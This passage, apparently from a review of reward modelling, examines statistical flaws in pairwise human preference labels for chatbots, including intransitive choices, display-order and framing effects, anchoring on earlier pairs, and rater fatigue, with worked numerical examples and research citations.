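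No set of rewards could reproduce 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. To see how much of this misfit could be chance, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the real number of votes for each pair. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one run in twenty. The p-value was 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the votes are independent.

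The effect is small. After allowing for sampling noise, the best set of rewards loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, which is roughly the loss from predicting 50% when the true share is 52%. A developer who only wanted to rank these chatbots could probably ignore it.

The finding also depends somewhat on how one handles the data. It remains significant when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant when pairs with fewer votes were also included. The simulations treat votes as independent, although one visitor may vote many times. Luo and Liu warn that dependence between repeated judgements can distort tests of this type.

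If limited attention caused the misfit, we might expect more of it where answers are harder to evaluate. The excess was largest for coding requests, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but the p-value was 0.088. Mathematics requests showed no excess, although checking those answers can be just as hard. Xing presents the results as evidence against a single reward scale for the pooled votes, and accepts that they do not establish limited attention as the cause.

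### Pooled raters and changing criteria

The most obvious rival explanation for a cycle in the labels is that they pool raters with different preferences. Suppose that a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

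*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if each rater's ranking is drawn at random, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. Real raters agree much more than that, so majority cycles should be rarer in practice. Labels can also fail the cycle test without a majority cycle, and this takes much less disagreement. For example, if all raters give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but half have a β of 2 and the other half pick at random, the pooled shares are 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 74% for A over C. The loop sum is then about 0.55, although each rater's labels would pass the test separately. Pooling over requests may have the same effect in Chatbot Arena, since one chatbot may be better at code and another at essays.

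Real cycles can also arise within one person. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are within three points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. If three applicants score 100, 102 and 104, and the lower scorers have more experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. A rater who chooses the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the better written one otherwise, could produce the same kind of cycle.

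Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, labelled a to e, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw each chance as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance of winning when comparing a with e. He invited back the eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates whose early choices showed this pattern, and each then judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. Six of the eight had at least one such majority cycle, and Tversky judged the violations of transitivity statistically significant for five.

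The article became a standard citation for the claim that people have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that it does not establish this claim, because averaging one person's choices over time can make transitive preferences look intransitive, just as averaging over people can. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his supervisor a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. She always chooses the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking changes from day to day, but it is transitive on each day.

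There is a limit to what such changes can explain. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However we mix rankings, the three shares therefore cannot total more than 200%. (The same limit applies in the other direction round the loop.) Psychologists call this the triangle inequality. Combined with the point about majority cycles, it lets us rule out some explanations of a failed test:

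| Choices | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total | Could varying β alone explain it? | Could mixed rankings alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing's three answers | 60% | 88% | 40% | 188% | Yes | Yes |
| Jim's supervisor | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 200% | No | Yes |
| Another supervisor in the same story | 90% | 90% | 30% | 210% | Yes | No |
| Tversky's participant, gambles a, c and e | 70% | 60% | 85% | 215% | No | No |

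The last row is weak evidence of a changing criterion because it rests on only 20 choices per pair. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of this participant's choices together, the p-value was 0.34. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limits for mixed rankings, but only one did so significantly. In a new experiment with 18 people and three sets of gambles, one person exceeded the limits significantly, on two of the sets. Most of the apparent irrationality could therefore come from people whose rankings were consistent at each moment but varied over time.

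*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Bayesian analyses of four replications, which found strong evidence against a changing mix of consistent rankings for about a quarter of participants. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adds response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Under that assumption, it finds cycles in two earlier experiments that neither noise nor a changing mix of rankings could explain. Some people probably do have intransitive preferences, at least among gambles designed to bring them out. But showing this took many repeated choices by the same person, which collectors of preference data for chatbots rarely ask for.

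Pooled pairwise labels can't be used to tell which types of rater produced them. If half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that the mix of raters is identifiable only if each rater ranks at least three answers. Records of who made each label would also help if each rater had judged enough of the same pairs.

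Display order is another possible cause. In the previous section, the push of 0.2 towards the first answer was a loop sum. We could attribute it to order only because we knew which answer came first each time and assumed that nothing else was wrong.

### Biases that pass the test

An error passes the test if it changes an answer's value to raters by the same amount in every comparison, as the bonus for length in the previous section does. Short-sightedness passes if raters discount the later consequences of every answer by the same rule. Loss aversion passes if they measure gains and losses from one fixed starting point. Confirmation bias passes if all the raters hold the same belief and give the same extra credit to any answer that supports it.

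The test detects errors that depend on which answers are paired, whether or not those errors do much harm. In Xing's example, most raters choose the better answer in every pair, yet their choices fail the test. If the same three answers instead have a β of 1 in every pair, and raters add a bonus of 3 to B because it sounds confident, the log-odds are −2 for A over B, 4 for B over C and 2 for A over C. These choices pass the test because −2 + 4 − 2 = 0, although 88% of raters prefer B to the better answer, A.

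## Can the effects of framing and display order be measured and removed?

An experiment can reveal a bias that the cycle test misses. A frame is a feature of the presentation that can change which option people choose but not how good the options are. Data collectors control the presentation, so they can vary a frame and check whether the labels change. Display order is the easiest frame to study because swapping two answers doesn't change either one.

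### Swapping the answers

Suppose the software picks the display order at random, and raters choose A 60% of the time when it appears first and 45% of the time when it appears second. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.41 and −0.20. As in the first section, half the difference between them is the push towards the first answer, and their average is the quality gap (strictly, β times the reward difference). The push is 0.30 and the quality gap is 0.10 in A's favour, so order affects the choice about three times as much as quality here.

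A Bradley–Terry model would have put the gap at 0.41, four times too high, if A had always appeared first, and would have ranked B above A if A had always appeared second. With a random order these errors cancel, even if nobody records the positions, and A's pooled share is 52.5%, with log-odds of 0.10. The first section gave four explanations for a 52.5% share. Randomising the order rules out position as the source of the remaining 0.10, but that gap could still reflect a large difference between the answers that is hard to see, or an influence unrelated to position.

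Pooling the two display orders underestimates the quality gap more when the position effect is stronger. If the quality gap and the position effect are both 2 in log-odds, raters choose A 98% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The pooled share is 74%, which implies a gap of only 1.05. Averaging the log-odds instead of the shares gives the correct gap of 2, but only if the dataset records the positions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports the same shift towards an even split when language models choose between two texts. In the median run, position alone decided 40% of the items.

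Separating the two effects for a single pair takes many labels. With 1,000 labels in each order, the push of 0.30 and the gap of 0.10 would both have a standard error of about 0.045, so the gap would be barely distinguishable from zero. An analyst can instead assume the push is the same for every pair and add one position term to the Bradley–Terry model. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons would then give that term a standard error of about 0.01.

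### What goes wrong without random order

When the order is not random, the effect of position is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that differs between positions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered hard science questions with four options, and the correct answer always came first. They chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other question sets that used a random order. People who knew 18% of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest would also have chosen the first option about 38% of the time, so the excess that the paper treats as a position bias could instead come from people knowing some of the answers.

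Human judgements of two persuaders in *PerSo* (2026) have the same problem, because the correct choice came second in most of the cases people saw. *PerSo* acknowledges this. The lean towards the second answer in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, mentioned in the first section, is ambiguous for a similar reason.

### How strongly position affects raters

When the display order is random, people seem to favor one position only slightly on average. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examines a set of human comparisons in which people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as an AI judge, chose the second response more than 60% of the time.

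An even split overall could hide raters who lean in opposite directions, so it helps to repeat the same pair with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of chatbots, did this for 10% of its comparisons. The human judgements matched more than 90% of the time on average, so order and random error together changed fewer than one in ten. (The three-day retest in the first section found only 68% agreement with no swap at all. The pairs in *PARIKSHA* may have been easier, and its raters could also declare a tie.)

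Position has more influence when the options are hard to tell apart. Reviewers in *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) chose which of several telescope images was most like a reference image, and they favoured images placed closer to it, most strongly when the candidates were very similar. The project's team suspects that reviewers chose by position when no candidate seemed better than another, and reports that the effect on its results was small. A position effect that is constant in log-odds would produce a similar pattern, because adding 0.30 to the log-odds raises the probability of choosing an image from 50% to 57%, but from 95% to only 96%.

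Evidence on how much the correction helps comes mainly from AI judges, whose position effects are often much larger than those of human raters. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested five AI judges on 729 image pairs with known human preferences. One judge picked the human favourite 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. Combining both orders raised that judge's agreement with people from 65.8% to 70.1%. Three other judges gained between 2.3 and 5.7 percentage points, and the judge with the smallest position effect gained nothing. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the five possible scores in a scoring guide. Balancing the order detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, mostly for strongly biased judges, and never made it detectably worse. For human raters with a small average position bias, we should expect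 balancing to do more to prevent occasional large errors than to raise overall accuracy.

### Preferences without log-odds

The calculation above assumes that the push is equally strong in both directions on the log-odds scale. That is plausible for a swap, but much less so for two versions of a set of instructions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method that needs no such scale. It makes four assumptions:

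- The option a person really prefers does not depend on the frame.
- The frame each person sees is random, or at least unrelated to how they would choose.
- A person who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- If the frame changes people's choices, it pulls them all in the same direction.

Applied to display order, the last assumption means that moving an answer to the first position never makes anyone reject it. Only three types of rater are then possible:

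| Type of rater | Choice when A is first | Choice when A is second | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | A | A | 45% |
| Always chooses B | B | B | 40% |
| Chooses whichever is first | A | B | 15% |

We can calculate the shares from the raters who choose the option shown second. When A is second, 45% of raters choose it, and when B is second, 40% do. These raters would choose the same option in either order. Because the order is random, we can add the two figures even though they come from different people, so nobody has to judge the pair twice. In total, 85% of raters are consistent, and 45/85, or about 53%, of them prefer A.

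The other 15% could all prefer B or all prefer A, so between 45% and 60% of all raters prefer A. We can't tell from these labels which answer most raters prefer.

This answer means something different from the quality gap of 0.10. The Bradley–Terry calculation treats A as slightly better and the disagreement as noise, whereas Goldin and Reck's method takes each consistent choice as that person's real preference and attributes the disagreement to differences in taste. If raters often change their minds for no reason, some choices will look consistent only by chance, and the third assumption fails.

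### Workers who follow the default

Goldin and Reck applied the method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm, which in April 1998 changed how new employees joined its pension plan. Before the change, employees had to opt in, and 49.1% enrolled. Afterwards the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. Each employee's frame depended on their date of hire rather than on random assignment, but the employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics.

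Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. How many of all the employees preferred to enrol depends on what we assume about the rest:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They are no keener to enrol than consistent employees | 49.1% to 77.7% |
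| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| They match consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have less at stake | 69.2% |

Averaging the log-odds of the two enrolment rates gives 71%, which is within the range of these estimates. Averaging the rates themselves gives 67.5%. Goldin and Reck similarly point out that splitting referendum voters evenly between two wordings biases the result towards 50%.

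People who follow a frame may have different preferences from those who don't, for at least two reasons. First, the same characteristic can affect both attention and preferences. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned less than $20,000. Among employees who chose consistently, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. Second, people make more effort when more is at stake. Someone who would lose a lot by not enrolling will fill in the form, while someone who barely cares will accept the default.

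Both reasons probably apply to raters. Experts may be less affected by position than novices and may also put more weight on accuracy. A rater who sees a dangerous error in one answer will reject that answer in either position, but a rater who sees only a small difference in style may choose whichever answer comes first. Keeping only the consistent raters may therefore give us the preferences of experts, or of people with strong feelings, rather than those of raters in general. Adjusting for recorded characteristics, as in the fourth row of the table, helps only if those characteristics account for the link between attention and preference.

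### Wording, instructions and reference answers

Other features of the screen are harder to treat as frames than display order. The first assumption requires the better answer to stay the same when the wording of the question changes. Switching from asking which answer to keep to asking which to discard seems to satisfy this, but switching from which is more helpful to which is safer does not, because those are different questions. Instructions can also change the standard raters use to judge answers. A rater who starts to choose shorter answers after reading "prefer concise answers" has followed the instructions, and correcting for that change would remove an effect the collector asked for.

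Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest treating a feature as part of the option if it would still matter when somebody else made the choice, and as part of the frame if it concerns only the act of choosing. The person who eventually uses a chatbot never sees the rater's screen, so the layout and order of that screen are part of the frame. The data collector still has to specify what "better" is intended to mean.

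Reference answers are difficult to treat as frames because they carry information. A rater who chooses A, then sees the correct solution and switches to B, has learned something, so it would be a mistake to count the two choices as equally good evidence and set the rater aside as inconsistent. The timing of a reference is closer to a true frame, since the rater ends up with the same information either way. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced people's own ratings more when they read it before the users' reviews than when they read it afterwards. The study measured product ratings, not choices between answers, but a collector who shows raters a reference could also test whether its timing matters.

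Random assignment is the easiest of the four assumptions to satisfy, because software can randomly give each rater one version of the instructions. Comparing labels from before and after a mid-project change to the instructions is much riskier, because the chatbots, requests and raters may also have changed.

The assumption about consistent choosers fails when raters make the same mistake under every frame. If a false claim in A sounds plausible, a rater may choose A in both orders and under both wordings. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden". The method would count this rater as preferring A.

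The last assumption, that a frame pushes everyone's choices in the same direction, looks safe for pension defaults. Goldin and Reck found that enrolment was higher under the opt-out plan in every group of employees they could observe. This does not prove the assumption, but lower enrolment in any group would have disproved it. The assumption is less safe for raters, because some may trust a reference answer and choose the response that resembles it, while others may suspect a trick and choose the other response.

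Even the effect of display order varies in direction, at least for AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders for 4.2%. The AI rater in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) chose the same winner 98.6% of the time when it received an identical request again, but changed its choice in almost 9% of pairs when the order was reversed. In one set of pairs, the changes favoured the second position. In another, order affected as many pairs, but the average effect was close to zero because the changes nearly cancelled out.

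A few raters who choose whichever answer comes second make little difference to the estimate for consistent raters. Suppose 5% of raters do this. The same shares of 60% and 45% then imply that 40% always choose A, 35% always choose B and 20% choose whichever comes first. Of the consistent raters, 53.3% prefer A, compared with 52.9% before. But the possible range for the share of all raters who prefer A widens from 45–60% to 40–65%. With no limit on the number who choose whichever comes second, the range becomes 5–100%, and an answer could lose under both frames even though most raters prefer it.

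### A frame that never varies

These methods work only on differences between frames, so they can't detect the effect of a frame that every comparison shares. Suppose every rater reads guidelines that stress politeness, and this adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing a polite answer. Swapping the answers or rewording the question doesn't change that effect if the guidelines stay the same, so the estimated quality gap includes it, like the length bonus in the second section.

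Goldin and Reck give an example with two biases. People choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, with one or the other as the default. Some accept the default, and the rest give too much weight to the present. Varying the default reveals the people who follow it. The rest choose the same payment under either default, and those who always take the early one appear to prefer it, although some would really prefer the later one. To detect this second bias, the experimenter would also have to vary when people choose. Each experiment removes only the effects of the frame it varies, and we have no list of all the frames that matter. Goldin and Reck also count the starting point from which people judge an option as a frame, which matters for gains and losses.

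### Leaving conflicts unresolved

Bernheim and Rangel count A as better than B for a given person only if that person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame. This avoids guessing what people would choose without a frame. If a rater chooses A in both display orders, A is better for that rater. If the rater chooses whichever answer comes first, the choices conflict and neither answer ranks above the other.

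In the earlier example, this rule would rank the two answers for 85% of raters and leave the other 15% without a ranking. But we can only tell which group a rater belongs to if they judge the pair in both orders, and their first judgement may influence the second. Goldin and Reck object that most datasets record each person's choice under only one frame, and that the rule gives no information about the people whom the frame affects most.

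The rule also becomes less informative as we add frames. A new wording can turn a clear ranking into a conflict but can never resolve one. It may be tempting to follow whichever choice the person makes under most frames. Bernheim and Rangel point out that we can invent any number of variants of a frame, so the count depends on which ones we happened to include. A rare presentation may also be the one that people understand best. For display order this is not much of a problem, because a pair has only two orders and each is the mirror image of the other. There is no such natural set of wordings, so an average over ten of them reflects the collector's choice of wordings as well as the raters' preferences. (Whether people have a stable preference behind their answers to reworded questions is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

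Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings never form a cycle, but the proof requires choices from larger sets as well as from pairs. When shown pairs, a rater may always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If we also offer all three and the rater takes A, then C no longer beats A every time both are available, and the cycle disappears. Pairwise preference data contain no choices from sets of three or more, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

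To reduce the number of conflicts, they propose ignoring choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. The evidence of misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choice, such as a test of what the person knew. Someone collecting preference labels could drop those from raters who can't answer a simple question about the second response. This would remove some position effects with good reason, but it requires information that the labels don't contain.

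### When more frames do not help

Observing a person's choices under every possible frame might not be enough to learn what they prefer. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, describe someone who ranks four options c, a, b, d from best to worst but is satisfied with either of the top two. This person looks through the options in the order displayed and takes the first satisfactory one. Someone who ranked a above c but was satisfied with the same two options would make the same choice in every order, so we can't tell from the choices whether a or c is better for the person.

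Raters who accept the first answer that seems good enough would behave this way. Suppose both answers seem good enough to most raters, so A wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second. The log-odds average to zero, so the usual correction rates the answers as equally good. But the raters who followed the order might all prefer A if they compared the two carefully. Applied to the same figures, Goldin and Reck's method shows only that 20% of raters are consistent and that between 10% and 90% of all raters prefer A.

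Benkert and Netzer compare this person with an online shopper who looks at the second page of results only if nothing on the first page is available. The shopper always chooses the best available product on the page they are looking at. With a and b on the first page and c and d on the second, the shopper's choices might show that a is better than b and c is better than d. If the website then swaps b and d, the choices might show that a is better than d and c is better than b. These two frames are enough to establish that a and c are the two best products, so showing them first will help the shopper whichever is better.

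The shopper and the easily satisfied person both fail to choose the best option because they stop looking too soon. Seeing their choices under more frames helps us work out the shopper's preferences, but not the easily satisfied person's. Benkert and Netzer assume that we already know which kind of person we are observing, and suggest that evidence such as eye-tracking could support that assumption.

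Changing how strongly the frame affects people may reveal more than adding frames. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this without changing people's preferences a decision quality instrument, and time pressure is one of their examples. Suppose that a random half of raters get extra time, and that A now wins 52% of the time when it comes first and 47% when it comes second. Then 47% of these raters always choose A, up from 45%, and 48% always choose B, up from 40%. Extra time has made another 10% of raters consistent, and only a fifth of those prefer A. Most of the raters who had followed the order therefore preferred B, unlike those who were already consistent.

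The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a small group. With 1,000 labels in each of the four conditions, the formula in Goldin and Reck's (2018) *Online Appendix* gives a standard error of 18 percentage points on that fifth. The estimate also assumes that raters who were already consistent had judged correctly without the extra time. If the extra time lets some of them notice a mistake they had missed in both orders, the calculation will attribute their change of mind to the wrong raters.

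## Can anchoring on earlier items be detected?

A suggested answer on the screen, the option read first, and the pairs a rater has just judged can all act as anchors. Swapping the answers measures the effect of the option read first, as the previous section explained, and collectors can vary a suggested answer to measure its effect in much the same way. Earlier pairs are harder to study because their effect is easy to confuse with the rater's own tastes.

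### Anchors shown with the task

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether an anchor has more influence when people see it before the relevant information. On average, the distance between a person's estimate and the anchor was 51% of the distance between the true value and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. People therefore stayed closer to an anchor they saw first, by about half a standard deviation.

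A numerical anchor affects a comparison when it is closer to one answer than to the other. Suppose one answer estimates a repair at $4,800 and the other at $2,000. If a random half of raters first see a quote of $5,000 and the rest see one of $1,900, any difference between the two groups' choices is an effect of the quote. The effect is a bias only if the quote contains no information about the right price.

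Agreement with a suggested label is poor evidence of anchoring, because suggestions often contain information. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw a model's suggestions agreed more with one another and were more accurate. They also overruled many wrong suggestions, marking as unrelated 99 tweets that the model had labelled as comments. A better test would make some suggestions at random and check whether raters still lean towards them. Accepting and rejecting a suggestion should take equal effort, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesises that people correct fewer suggestions when corrections mean more work.

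### Which anchors cancel out

*Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), a collection on biases in crowdsourced data, describes workers who judge whether products are paella pans. The workers are more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan as relevant after seeing several products unrelated to cooking than after seeing several real paella pans.

Now suppose the worker has to choose which of two saucepans is more like a paella pan. If the earlier products add 2 to the scores of both saucepans, the difference between the scores doesn't change, and neither does the probability of choosing each one. This anchor can't be detected from the labels, but it doesn't bias them either, which is an advantage of comparisons over ratings.

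An anchor does not cancel if it changes which attributes the rater cares about. To allow for this, we can write the choice as

log-odds of choosing A = (weight on accuracy × A's advantage in accuracy) + (weight on length × A's advantage in length)

and let the weights depend on the previous pair. Suppose A is more accurate by 1 and B is longer by 1. With weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on length, the log-odds are 0.5 and raters choose A 62% of the time. But if the long answer in the previous pair contained a crucial detail that the short one missed, raters might now give length a weight of 1.2. The log-odds fall to −0.2, and only 45% choose A. In Xing's equation, with β at 1, this is a default term (η) of −0.7 that depends on both the previous pair and the current one. If the previous pair had instead multiplied both weights by the same number, the effect would be a change in β.

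How much anchoring distorts the labels depends on the mix of earlier pairs. If those pairs are as likely to raise the weight raters give to length as to lower it, the effects mostly average out and look like noise. If long answers are better in most of a project's pairs, raters may overweight length throughout, and the labels will contain a length bonus like the one in the second section.

### Anchored on long answers, or fond of them?

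Differences in taste between raters can produce the same pattern as anchoring. Suppose every pair has a long answer and a short one of equal quality, and raters choose the long answer 68% of the time after choosing a long one, but 32% of the time after choosing a short one. Anchoring could explain this, but the same rates would appear if half the raters chose long answers 80% of the time, the other half chose them 20% of the time, and no choice affected the next. A rater who has just chosen a long answer would then have an 80% chance of being from the group that prefers them, so the chance of choosing a long answer again would be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

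Regressing each choice on the previous choice therefore can't separate the two explanations. Regressing it on the previous pair can, provided that the software chose that pair at random. Suppose the software first shows each rater either a pair in which the long answer is clearly better or one in which the short answer is clearly better, and 90% of raters choose the better answer. An evenly matched pair follows. The table gives the share of raters who choose the long answer in the current pair:

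| What we know about the previous pair | Different tastes, no anchoring | Same tastes, anchoring on the last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rater chose the long answer from an even pair | 68% | 68% |
| Rater chose the short answer from an even pair | 32% | 32% |
| Software assigned a pair with a better long answer | 50% | 64% |
| Software assigned a pair with a better short answer | 50% | 36% |

Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of tastes, so without anchoring they would make the same choices afterwards. In the first group, 90% have just chosen a long answer and 10% a short one, so anchoring gives 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 32% = 64%.

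We can also estimate the effect of the earlier choice itself. The assignment changed the earlier choice for 80% of raters and shifted the later one by 29 percentage points. Dividing 29 by 80% gives an effect of 36 percentage points, the gap between 68% and 32%. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It assumes that the earlier pair influences the later choice only through what the rater chose, but reading a good long answer might have its own effect. Vision researchers face a similar problem. *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness* (2026) reanalysed data from observers who reproduced the tilt of a striped pattern, and the estimated pull of the previous pattern changed shape after the analysis removed the influence of the previous response. The simpler comparison of 64% with 36% doesn't need the instrumental variable assumption, and it shows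 that something about the earlier pair affected the later choice.

Longer records of each rater help a little even without random assignment. If tastes are fixed, the choice from two pairs ago predicts the current one as well as the last choice does, 68% of the time. In the anchoring example, the choice from two pairs ago predicts the current one only 56% of the time. But older choices would also be less informative if tastes changed over the day or if similar requests came in batches.

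### Testing for the influence of earlier pairs

Political scientists already have data suitable for detecting anchoring, from conjoint experiments. In these experiments, people choose between two profiles, such as two candidates for office, and the software sets each profile's attributes at random. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) presents a test of whether the previous pair's attributes change how people weigh those of the current pair.

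The test fits a model of the current choice that includes interactions between the attributes of the current and previous pairs, and adds up the squares of the interaction coefficients. It then redraws the previous pairs many times by the same random procedure, keeps everything else fixed, and recalculates the total each time. If the real total is larger than nearly all the recalculated ones, the earlier pairs affected later choices. The p-value is valid however people make their choices, since it relies only on the known randomisation. The test can detect effects in either direction. For example, people might feel they relied too much on profession last time and look harder at country of origin now.

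Ham and colleagues found no significant carryover in either of two experiments, one about immigrants (p = 0.12) and one about political candidates (p = 0.97). In the first, 1,396 people made five choices each. These results are weak evidence that carryover is absent, because the test doesn't estimate how large an effect it could have missed and, with five choices per person, uses only the second and fourth as outcomes. *Newsalyze* (2021) did find weak carryover effects in another conjoint experiment, on how people notice bias in news articles.

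*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) describes a simpler check, which compares an attribute's average effect across tasks. If length affects choices more in the fifth comparison than in the first, something changed during the session, but the cause could be fatigue rather than anchoring. The first comparison is a useful benchmark because no earlier item could have influenced it.

People who collect chatbot preferences could run the randomised test without a new experiment if their software already draws each rater's next pair at random and their dataset records rater IDs and the order of pairs. The analyst must group choices by what the rater saw earlier, such as whether the longer answer was also the more accurate one, rather than by what the rater chose. Chatbot Arena is unsuitable because visitors write their own requests and each choice affects the next pair, as the first section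 explained. Detecting small effects also takes many labels. With 5,000 choices in each group, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of one percentage point.

A positive result would not show which weights are right. A rater who has just seen confident code fail may check the next answer more carefully, and we might want to keep that effect.

### How large are sequence effects?

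Most of the evidence comes from ratings of single items. In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) asked people to estimate lengths and trained a model to correct each response for the influence of recent ones. The correction reduced error by more than 20%. They could train and check the model because they knew the true lengths, but people who collect preference labels rarely have an equivalent.

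Large observational datasets give conflicting results. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found that high ratings tend to follow high ratings, even after adjusting for each user's and each item's average. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, studied 2.2 million Yelp ratings and 4.2 million Amazon ratings and found that ratings shifted away from the reviewer's previous ones. Neither study could control what people rated next. Someone who watches several films by a favourite director will give a run of high ratings without any anchoring.

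Randomizing the order removes this problem. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers each scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower scores when they appeared later, and the best item got somewhat higher scores. The paper's explanation is that workers start cautiously because they don't know what is coming, then spread their scores more confidently as they learn the range of the items.

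*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed the effect themselves: after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. In a pairwise task, such a shift would probably affect both texts and largely cancel out, so sequence effects should be smaller in comparisons than in ratings. I know of no good estimate of their size in comparisons of chatbot answers.

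### Fatigue and learning

The workers who learned the range of items were not necessarily anchored on any particular one. In pairwise data, this learning would appear as a β that rises during the session. Fatigue would lower β. If tired raters fall back on a habit such as choosing the longer answer, fatigue would instead increase η, and the string of long answers they choose would look just like anchoring.

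Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tracked three native speakers of Setswana who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the annotators were labelling with little attention. Anchoring on the previous label would also produce longer runs, and a change in the tweets might too. Even if each label were independent of the last, the dataset's overall proportions of labels would give an average run of about 1.6.

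Haste does not seem to explain the falling agreement. The annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The time between annotators' labels predicted agreement better than their speed did. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Later batches took longer and coincided with university deadlines, so the study can't isolate the cause.

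Other studies found little sign of fatigue. *Cascading Biases* (2022) studied crowd workers who wrote questions about passages. The number of examples a worker had completed was almost uncorrelated with three signs of taking shortcuts (correlations between −0.09 and 0.02). Ham and colleagues also found no significant fatigue in their two experiments, and they cite earlier work in which results held up when people made as many as 30 choices. But choosing between short profiles is much less tiring than reading long answers all day.

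We can separate fatigue from anchoring by comparing raters who are at the same point in a session but have just seen different, randomly assigned pairs. They should be equally tired and equally practiced, so a difference in their choices must come from the content of those pairs.

Hidden repeats reveal slower changes in a rater's standards. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) asked two annotators to mark sentences they found annoying, and showed each of them 80 sentences twice. One annotator gave 61 of the repeated sentences the same label both times, and the other gave 67 the same label. One annotator used "annoying" more often in a second batch labelled on a different day, although the rate was flat within each batch. Because the sentences came in random order, drift like this affects all groups of sentences alike and distorts comparisons between groups less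 than the overall rate.

### A proposed audit of raters' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check whether distressed raters prefer soothing answers, the effect described in the first section. Their most direct prediction is that this preference grows with a rater's cumulative exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records of individual raters that only the companies hold.

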